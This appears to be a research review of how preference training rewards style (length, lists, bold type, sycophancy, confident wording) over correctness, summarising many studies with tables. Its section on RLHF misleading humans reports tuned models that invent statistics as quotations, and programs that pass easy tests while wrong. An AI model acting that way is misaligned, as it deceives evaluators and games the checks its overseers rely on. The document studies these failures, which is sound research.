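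Even at the end, the models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the human votes did. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models still rely too much on style. They may be right, but a perfect judge could show the same gap. Suppose that being the better answer has a correlation of 0.4 with length, and that a fifth of the votes, at random, go to the wrong answer. The votes would then have a correlation of only 0.24 with length, while the perfect judge's choices would have a correlation of 0.4.

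The change also appeared in best-of-N sampling. When *WorldPM* checkpoints chose among 256 answers per prompt, the chosen answers got shorter as training went on, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model. The AlpacaEval judge preferred long answers, so the larger model's advantage was visible only after a correction for length, and a developer who relied on the raw score could have missed it.

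### From the reward to the policy

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the role of length throughout RLHF on three datasets. WebGPT has human labels on answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD consists of conversations with machine-made labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they compared the rewards of similar-length answers from before and after training, since any rise that remained had to come from something else.

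| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is chosen (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Accuracy of the reward model (%) | 61.5 | 70 | 80 |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not due to length (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the weakest preference for length in its labels, but its reward is the most strongly tied to length and its answers lengthened the most. Its reward model was also the least accurate, which fits the idea that a reward model relies on style when it can't detect quality, although three datasets are too few to prove it. On Stack, the original answers were already near the maximum length, so there was little room to raise the reward by making them longer.

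Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. A simulated panel of LLM judges preferred the resulting policies to the untuned model in 56, 59 and 64 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. With the learned reward, the figures were 58, 58 and 63 per cent. The longest of eight untuned answers won only 48, 57 and 52 per cent of comparisons, even though those answers were longer on two of the datasets, which suggests that the judges weren't just favouring length. Training for length also seems to have made the answers more descriptive. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty helped by discouraging the model from padding its answers with repetition.

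Even a small share of biased pairs can make a reward model favour formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list from an UltraFeedback training set, then added pairs whose answers differed only in a list, with the list version always chosen. When these pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the reward model's preference for the list version rose from 51 to 77.5 per cent on test pairs of the same kind. With only 0.14 per cent, it reached 71.5 per cent. For bold type, adding pairs that made up 0.7 per cent of the data raised the preference from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

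The formula for the weight on style explains why so few pairs suffice. Pairs without lists add nothing to the average difference in lists, μ_s, or to the average squared difference, V_s. If a fraction ε of the pairs differ by one list, and the list is always in the winner, both averages equal ε. The two responses in each added pair don't differ in quality, so C is zero and the weight is proportional to μ_s / V_s, which is 1 for any ε. A smaller fraction slows learning but doesn't change the weight that training approaches. In ordinary data, the response with more lists sometimes loses, which lowers the weight.

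Zhang and colleagues next used these reward models to tune policies. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each prompt, then trained it with DPO on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The tuned model used more lists and bold type with every reward model, including the one whose training data contained neither. That reward model slightly preferred bold type, and it may also have rewarded something that tends to come with formatting.

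Methods that keep collecting new answers during training add more formatting. In a second experiment with a less format-heavy model, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO both produced more lists and bold type than a single round of DPO with the same number of prompts. After its first 20,000 prompts, the model trained with repeated rounds used about as much formatting as the single-round model did after 60,000. Having the reward model score new answers affected formatting more than the number of pairs did.

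Optimization can weaken a bias as well as strengthen it. Shapira and colleagues collected questions in which the user voices a wrong belief and, for each one, 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, so an average over all questions can hide both effects.

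Their analysis also shows that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, whether the reward favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Counting votes isn't enough to predict this, because a few near-unanimous comparisons can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine comparisons, but only 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The log-odds are 0.2 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is negative and the reward favours correction.

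### What people liked in a tuned model

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the pooled ratings of PRISM's participants. They trained a second, personalised version that also learned a representation of each participant. Two years after the original study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to compare these two models with the untuned Llama and with a Llama whose prompt described the participant.

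Participants didn't know which model was which. They talked to all four side by side in four rounds, one each on any subject, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they picked the best opening reply, continued the conversations for at least two minutes, and then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100. They picked the personalised model's opening reply 31.8 per cent of the time, the pooled model's 28.5 per cent, the untuned model's 22.0 per cent and the prompted model's 17.7 per cent.

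The tuned models' opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model and 262 for the prompted one. They were longer even though the training data offered only a narrow range of lengths to learn from, because the answers in PRISM came from models instructed to stay below 50 words. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being picked by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage over the untuned one, but the personalised model kept a significant lead.

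GPT-5.4 graded all the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. One of them, relationship-seeking, means acting as a companion rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. The table shows how the tuned models differed from the other two, and how many rating points were associated with one extra point on each trait, holding length and the other traits constant.

| Trait | Difference in tuned models | Rating points per point of the trait |
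|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no significant effect |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution to the ratings, about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. The tuned models seem to have gained more from being specific, which most people would call a mark of quality, than from the two social traits together. These are associations, and the first column compares the tuned models with the untuned and prompted models combined, so some of the difference may come from the prompted one.

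The rise in sycophancy seems to reflect what raters prefer rather than a misreading of their labels. Two years later, people from the group that supplied the original ratings rated sycophantic conversations higher, even at equal length. Kirk and colleagues worry about how such traits affect users over time, which ratings given after a few minutes of conversation can't measure.

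## Style in place of correctness in maths, code and instruction following

People in PRISM-X judged conversations with no answer key, so nobody can tell how often they were wrong to prefer a longer reply. But a script can mark responses to school maths problems, programming exercises and instructions such as "use exactly two sentences". If preference training on such tasks teaches style in place of correctness, accuracy drops, or stays flat where better data would have raised it. Much of the evidence comes from preference pairs made with the size rule used for Olmo 3, which always prefers the larger model's answer.

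### The larger model always wins

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", even when neither answer is good. In their definition, the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write, so supervised fine-tuning on it doesn't improve the model and may make it worse. But preference training on the pair makes the model's answers better than the chosen one.

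In the main test, the chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. DPO on these pairs raised the average score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open supervised fine-tuned model, from 57.2 to 63.4 across 11 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 3B itself averages 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, for which GPT-4o ranked answers from much larger models, gave 63.0. With the Qwen pairs, the score rose from 76.0 to 83.4 on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and from 71.3 to 78.6 on IFEval, which tests instructions that a script can verify. Only the score on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell, from 86.2 to 84.4.

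*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same pattern in a reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered every score, while DPO with those answers as the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones brought strong gains in maths and code. DPO also gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point.

The same extrapolation occurs with purely stylistic differences. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on answers that differed in their number of bold section headers, then counted the headers in its replies to new prompts.

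| Training | Mean number of headers |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 headers | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headers chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headers chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headers chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model towards the three headers in its examples. DPO trained it only to prefer more headers, so it went far past three and turned almost every word into a header, even though the preferred and rejected responses differed by just one.

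To explain why a weak pair can help a strong model, Geng and colleagues analysed a linear classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Training moves the student along the difference between its two teachers, towards the chosen one and away from the rejected one. If the chosen teacher is more accurate, this difference points partly towards the truth, and the rest of it consists of the teachers' errors. Some training then helps if

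(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

Here α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles that the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student make with the true direction. The overlap is large when the teachers' errors point the same way as the student's. Random errors in thousands of dimensions hardly overlap, so most pairs of teachers that differ in accuracy will work.

The guarantee covers only a limited amount of training. In an example from the paper, a student is 80 per cent accurate and its teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate. If none of their errors overlap, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2 per cent. With unlimited training it would fall to 57 per cent, below both teachers, because the student would end up copying the difference between them, errors included. Real language models gained far more than 0.2 points, so the example doesn't indicate the size of the effect,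 but it shows that accuracy can depend heavily on when training stops.

### What a fixed pair of generators gives away

A stylistic habit is less harmless than a random error, because it recurs in pair after pair. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* derives how well such a habit predicts the label. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's answers that have some feature, and p_r the share of the smaller model's. Someone who guesses that the answer with the feature is the chosen one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, will be right with probability

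1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Suppose the larger model's answer is always labelled as chosen, and that the larger model uses headers in 70 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 20 per cent. Only the chosen answer has headers in 56 per cent of pairs. In another 38 per cent, both answers or neither have them, so a guess based on headers is a coin flip. Such guesses are therefore right 75 per cent of the time. If the larger model is correct 80 per cent of the time and the smaller one 60 per cent, guesses based on correctness are right only 60 per cent of the time. Headers predict the label better even though the larger model is better at the task, and collecting more pairs from the same two models won't change that.

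The proof assumes that the two models write their answers independently, but the formula holds without this assumption because only the difference between the two rates matters. The formula also holds within each type of task, where a shortcut can exist even if it cancels out across the whole dataset.

Pan and colleagues' result for a perfectly optimised policy gives the effect of training on such pairs. If headers and correctness are unrelated within each model's answers and β is 1, training multiplies the probability of a wrong answer with headers, relative to a correct answer without them, by 3.5. Accuracy can still rise, because training also favours correct answers over wrong ones of the same style. A policy that started at 70 per cent correct, with headers unrelated to correctness, would end at 86 per cent.

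A shortcut therefore lowers accuracy only if there is some further reason. The policy may be able to get more of the style only by giving up some correctness. The shortcut may also slow learning, because DPO takes smaller steps on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Once headers alone have cut the probability of the wrong order from 50 to 5 per cent, the model learns about correctness from that pair at a tenth of the original rate. In a short training run, it may learn little besides the style.

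### Gains that fail to arrive

To compare fixed pairs with mixed data, the researchers took a dataset made for the small open model OLMo2-1B, in which an LLM judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts and replaced all the answers with those of a single pair of models, always preferring the larger model's answer. They then ran DPO for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. For OLMo2-1B, the single-pair figures are averages over five pairs of generators. The last two columns are averages over six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For these models, the single pair of generators is Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. MBPP, like HumanEval, tests short programs.

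| Benchmark | OLMo2-1B, original data | OLMo2-1B, single pair | Six others, original data | Six others, single pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | +7.8 | −0.3 | +8.8 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | +6.3 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | +0.6 | −1.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | not tested | not tested | +1.6 | −1.3 |
| MBPP (code) | not tested | not tested | −0.3 | −3.6 |

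On an average that includes a truthfulness test, OLMo2-1B gained 4.80 points with the original data and lost 0.14 with single pairs. The damage to the other six models was mostly in instruction following and code. Qwen1.5-7B, for example, lost 9.3 points on the coding benchmark MBPP. Their maths hardly suffered, but OLMo2-1B missed out on almost six points on the maths benchmark GSM8K.

The paper attributes these results to shortcuts. Part of its evidence is that, during training, policies ranked the single-pair data correctly more often than the original data, by a margin of about 27 per cent, yet did worse on the benchmarks. This is what we would expect if the policies had found an easy cue. But a judge's labels contain mistakes and close calls that a fixed rule avoids, so they would be harder to fit even if both datasets taught only quality.

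Length is an obvious candidate for the cue, but it can't be the main explanation for OLMo2-1B. The larger model's answer was longer in 82 per cent of the Qwen3 pairs and 87 per cent of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55 per cent in the original data. In pairs from the OLMo2 family, however, it was longer less than half the time, and those pairs harmed OLMo2-1B more than the Qwen3 pairs did. The researchers also used a version of DPO that divides by the length of the answer, which should weaken the shortcut of favouring longer answers.

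They next tested how well formatting alone could predict which answers to GSM8K questions were chosen and which were rejected. Their predictor, a logistic regression, ignored content and used 11 features, such as boxed answers, bold type, bullet points and the number of LaTeX symbols. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random chosen answer scores higher than a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The AUROC was 83 per cent for a pair of OLMo2 models whose answers differed little in length, and 100 per cent for another pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can be.

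These figures show that a formatting shortcut was available, but they cover only school maths, where the six other models lost least. Nobody measured formatting in the answers to the coding and instruction prompts. The researchers also didn't intervene on style directly, for instance by giving both answers the same format and retraining. They considered this impractical for a large, mixed dataset, because the relevant features differ between domains and nobody could list them all in advance.

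Two other explanations would produce similar losses. The original data differs from the single pairs in how the winner was decided as well as in the number of generators. A judge who reads the answers can reward the one that follows the instruction, while the size rule often picks one that doesn't. This difference could explain much of the gap on IFEval even if formatting played no role.

DPO can also lower accuracy without any stylistic shortcut. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, give an example with three programs that a model writes with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The only training pair prefers the first to the second. A policy with probabilities 0.2, 0 and 0.8 fits this pair perfectly, yet it writes the preferred program less often than before. If the third program has a bug, accuracy falls. In their experiments with small coding models,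 DPO lowered the probability of preferred answers along with the rest. Geng and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained Tülu to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 72B to those from the 32B or 14B version. These were the only two of 21 pairings that left Tülu worse than it started.

The single-pair results also depend on the learning rate. At the rates that suited the original data, training on single pairs often caused severe losses, so the researchers searched lower rates for most of these runs. The average of −0.14 for OLMo2-1B comes from those lower rates. This fits the linear classifier example, in which training on a weak pair helps at first but hurts if it continues for long.

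None of this explains why Geng and colleagues got such different results when they trained OLMo2-7B on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. Their model reached an average of 55.0, against 54.8 with the multi-model data made for it. The student's size alone doesn't explain the conflict, since several of the models that did badly on single pairs also had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A difference in the pairs may be a better explanation. In Geng and colleagues' data, the chosen answers were shorter on average, at 709 tokens against 777, apparently because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space. A policy can learn to avoid such repetition without harm. They didn't check how well formatting alone could separate their pairs, so their two generators may simply have had more similar styles.

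### Mixing the generators

If the problem comes from the habits of two particular models, adding answers from other pairs of models should reduce it, because it then depends on the average gap in style across pairs. Suppose the larger model uses headers more often than the smaller one by 50 percentage points in one pair, less often by 40 in a second and more often by 20 in a third. The average gap is 10 points, and headers predict the label only 55 per cent of the time. Mixing pairs won't remove a habit that better models generally share, such as writing longer answers.

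*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests two versions of this remedy, both without a judge. One pools seven of the generators from the earlier experiments and always uses the larger models' answers as the chosen ones. The other sorts nine generators into three tiers by their scores in maths, instruction following and code, and prefers the answer from the higher tier. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks.

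| Trained model | Original data with judge | Average single pair | Seven generators | Nine generators in tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

On average, using seven generators recovered about a tenth of the gap to the original data, and using nine recovered a little over a quarter. The gain with nine came mostly from instruction following, where the average change on IFEval rose from +1.5 with single pairs to +6.6. GSM8K scores did not improve.

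Pooling the seven models was a weak test because each model always appeared on the same side of the preference pair, so a policy that recognised which model wrote a response could still predict every label. In the version with nine models, the three in the middle tier won some pairs and lost others, which makes the writer's identity a less reliable cue. But the tiers were based partly on IFEval scores, with the top models above 70 and the bottom ones between 16 and 47. The improvement on IFEval may therefore come from a clearer training signal for instruction following as much as from weaker stylistic cues.

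Mixed generators may also protect against traits that formatting tests would miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examines the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, half of which came from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. When a user objected to the model's correct answer to a multiple-choice question, the model switched to a wrong one 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent after it. This increase would not show up on a benchmark where the model answers each question only once.

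Training on the fixed pair alone gave 35 per cent, and swapping the labels on the same answers gave 0.6 per cent. The other main part of the data, in which GPT-4.1 had picked winners from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half the full dataset's increase. Yet the chosen answers didn't agree with users more often than the rejected ones (5.9 against 6.4 per cent). Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible also had little effect, so what the policy learned came from small contributions across the whole dataset.

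The researchers call this trait sycophancy, and Qwen3-32B switches answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. But some of the switching could be obedience, because six of the eleven objections contain an order such as "Correct yourself", and a model that has learned to follow instructions better may follow that order too.

### Pairs of wrong answers

Using the same generator for both the chosen and rejected answers removes the difference between generators. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, had Nemotron-4B write solutions to 3,500 maths problems and used them to train the larger Nemotron-8B with DPO. They compared all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers on the chosen and rejected sides. Before DPO, the model scored 71.1 per cent on maths. Training it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0, and training it on pairs in which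 both answers were wrong raised it to 71.9. The other two combinations, including the one that preferred incorrect answers to correct ones, scored between 71.9 and 73.0.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, since the final answer made so little difference. Their experiment is hard to interpret that way because they name no rule for deciding which of two wrong solutions is the chosen one. If they chose at random, the reasoning in the chosen solutions was no better on average than in the rejected ones, so there was no difference in quality to learn. It is also odd that training a model to prefer wrong answers to right ones produced a gain. When Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer a weaker model's answers to a stronger one's, the average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2.

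A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the gains were only 0.8 to 1.9 points. Training on solutions to maths problems may also help, whichever solution is preferred. The experiment does show that the correctness of the final answer mattered surprisingly little in this setting.

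Their other experiments are better evidence for reasoning quality. They took all the rejected answers from the small model s1-3B and the chosen ones from progressively stronger models. As the chosen model got stronger, accuracy in maths barely changed, but scores in science and code rose steadily. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120b, rated the solutions from 1 to 5. The gap between chosen and rejected answers in "step coherence", meaning that each step follows from the last, grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B as the chosen model to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and step coherence was the most reliable way to pick them.

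These ratings could partly reflect form. Lee and colleagues didn't control for length or formatting, and one of their five ratings explicitly penalises digressions and repetition. The ratings also overlap heavily. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gap in step coherence, 87 per cent were also among the 1,000 with the largest gap in overall strategy. It is therefore hard to tell whether coherent steps in particular made the difference, or whether tidier presentation contributed.

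In maths, form and reasoning aren't always separable. Geng and colleagues read some of their pairs and found questions where the 3B model wrote out its working and the 1.5B model gave only an answer. Learning to write out its working can make a language model's answers more accurate, because the model can use each step to produce the next. Headers and bold type have no such obvious benefit. Training on pairs with the same layout, length and number of steps, in which one solution contains an invalid step, could separate reasoning from presentation, but none of these papers includes that test.

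### Planted shortcuts

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the Scale study mentioned earlier, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO. Unlike DPO, KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad. The researchers deliberately put a misleading pattern into 10 or 90 per cent of the training examples. In the affected examples of one maths training set, correct solutions always included a word such as "the" or "number", and incorrect ones never did. The table gives the average accuracy of three Llama models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, first with 10 per cent misleading examples and then with 90.

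| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, a common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths, results only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document questions, a common word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Document questions, a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Document questions, answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
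| Document questions, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions, a tiny vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Two more instruction tasks combined a required last word for every sentence with either a length limit or a forbidden word. They were too hard to be very informative. Supervised fine-tuning scored zero on both, and DPO never averaged above 14 per cent.

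DPO and KTO were more accurate in maths, and supervised fine-tuning was usually more accurate on document questions, so Shuieh and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the task. But higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more resistance to the planted pattern. Between the 10 and 90 per cent settings, DPO lost the least accuracy, never more than 3 points, while supervised fine-tuning lost 36 points when most of its training answers were "no answer".

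DPO may have held up because it changed the models so little. It made one pass through the data, while supervised fine-tuning made three at a learning rate almost seven times as high. On document questions, DPO's accuracy stayed between 28 and 31 per cent whatever the researchers planted. The researchers report no scores for the untuned models, but Geng and colleagues measured 83.7 per cent on GSM8K for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the planted-word maths task, which uses GSM8K problems, that model scored 79 per cent after DPO and 51 to 53 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The tests aren't identical, but the gap suggests that most of the harm from supervised fine-tuning in maths did not come from the planted word.

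The purely stylistic patterns (a common word or a date) barely reduced accuracy with any method. The large losses came from patterns that changed the answer itself, such as refusing to answer or looking only at the end of the document. A model can put "the" into a solution without getting the sum wrong, so even a policy that had fully learned this shortcut would lose no accuracy.

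## Convincing but wrong answers in tasks that are hard to check

A script can check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether a treatment plan is sound or a research idea is worth pursuing. People who rate such work have to rely on what they can check in the time they have. In the noisy example, training moved weight from quality to style as quality became harder to detect, so preference training seems most likely to produce convincing but wrong answers on these tasks.

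### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A second group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source did.

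They then used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They even reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers used their own labels as the expert standard and concede that these labels were not strictly unbiased.

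By contrast, the researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, which used long words and technical terms, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed. On this data, readers would have been right to trust complex answers more.

Asking raters about each kind of error separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues marked answers to a different prompt as less factual as well as irrelevant, even though an off-topic statement can be true. The evidence about training is weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but it also differed from them in many other ways.

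### Training against hurried readers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge whether the model's program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

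For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained to imitate people's judgments of such arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward came from a script that ran the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
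|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs judged correct (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after tuning and spending slightly longer on programs from the tuned model. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

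The original question-answering model's wrong answers were often easy to spot, for instance because it started an argument for answer A and ended it in favour of B. The tuned model argued consistently for its wrong answers, backed them with selected passages or invented evidence, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. In one case it presented made-up statistics as quotations, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

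Only part of this is style. Presenting evidence as a quotation is stylistic, but inventing a statistic changes what the answer claims. Consistency is normally a sign of quality, but the tuned model achieved it without being right more often. Researchers could measure the part due to style by rewriting the tuned model's arguments in the original model's style, keeping every claim, and asking new evaluators to judge both versions, which Wen and colleagues didn't do.

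The programming result has even less to do with a preference for style, because the reward script ran the code without assessing its appearance. The policy learned to pass a test that was too easy. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them harder to read, and they often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, a wrong program from the tuned model passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's. A wrong program from the original model passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

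### A disputed experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The policy received only its opening, because the program cut the input to fit a 482-token limit. They used GPT-4o to estimate that 88.6 per cent of the shortened training passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original setup, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

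They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, giving the full passage to both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can take longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they used the new model and prompts but cut the passage as before, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that such truncation is common in popular training software. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. But their evaluators, who had three minutes with the passage, correctly judged 57 to 59 per cent of the original model's answers. A hurried reader therefore seems to have a little information about correctness that this reward model lacked.

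The critique doesn't refute all of the original finding. Chandna and colleagues say that reward hacking disappeared even with the shortened passages, meaning that accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose. But Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, which can happen while accuracy stays flat. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the 28 per cent of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that a tight limit on output could favour dense code, but they would be surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

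The size of the effect on question answering is therefore a poor estimate of the effect in ordinary RLHF. The experiment resembles an extreme case of the noisy example, and accuracy rose once both models had the information needed to judge correctness.

### Research ideas in different wording

Language models now generate research ideas far faster than anyone can test them, and developers use LLM judges to choose which to pursue. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such judges with a benchmark called SciStyleBench. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making it wordier, more confident or more visionary. Others removed the substance, added to it or introduced a logical flaw.

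The style index in the table is the average absolute difference between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and for a neutral paraphrase. The next column shows how often the judge gave the higher score to the version with more substance. The last column shows how often a sound idea in plain wording beat a weak one in persuasive wording. These judges saw only the idea, with no related literature.

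| Judge | Style index | More substance scored higher (%) | Plain sound idea beat persuasive weak one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86 | 94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 2 | 1 |

The index alone is a poor guide to a judge's quality. The smaller Qwen model reacted more to style than the larger one, yet it was much better at recognising substance. A judge that gives every idea the same score would have a perfect style index, and a specialised reviewing model came close to this in one setting. The index also doesn't show whether a style raised or lowered scores, and it counts random variation in a judge's scores as sensitivity to style. The other two columns treat ties as failures, so 50 per cent is not the chance level.

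Style affected ratings of clarity most, which is reasonable because rewording an idea can make it clearer. Its effect on feasibility ratings was the second largest and is harder to defend. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, changing the style altered 4.6 per cent of the top five and 15.9 per cent of the top thirty. Some of those changes could come from real differences in content. Human annotators judged that about 93 per cent of a sample of rewrites preserved the substance. They judged that about 90 per cent kept the same quality, but that only 82.5 per cent of the most heavily promotional versions did.

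Asking judges to consider the influence of style before scoring raised the share of pairs in which the sound plain idea won only from 55 to 57 per cent, averaged over the four judges and three settings. Ji and colleagues then trained a separate module to describe each idea's style and warn the judge about it, which raised the share to 90 per cent. The average style index fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, so most of the gain came from recognising substance. If the module also labels the hollow and flawed versions as such, it may be revealing part of the correct answer to the judge.

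### A phrase that looks careful

Some wording does little harm in one answer but becomes a problem when it is common across a whole literature. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted "rather than" in papers on language technology. The phrase appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, it used the phrase about twice per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 times in the originals.

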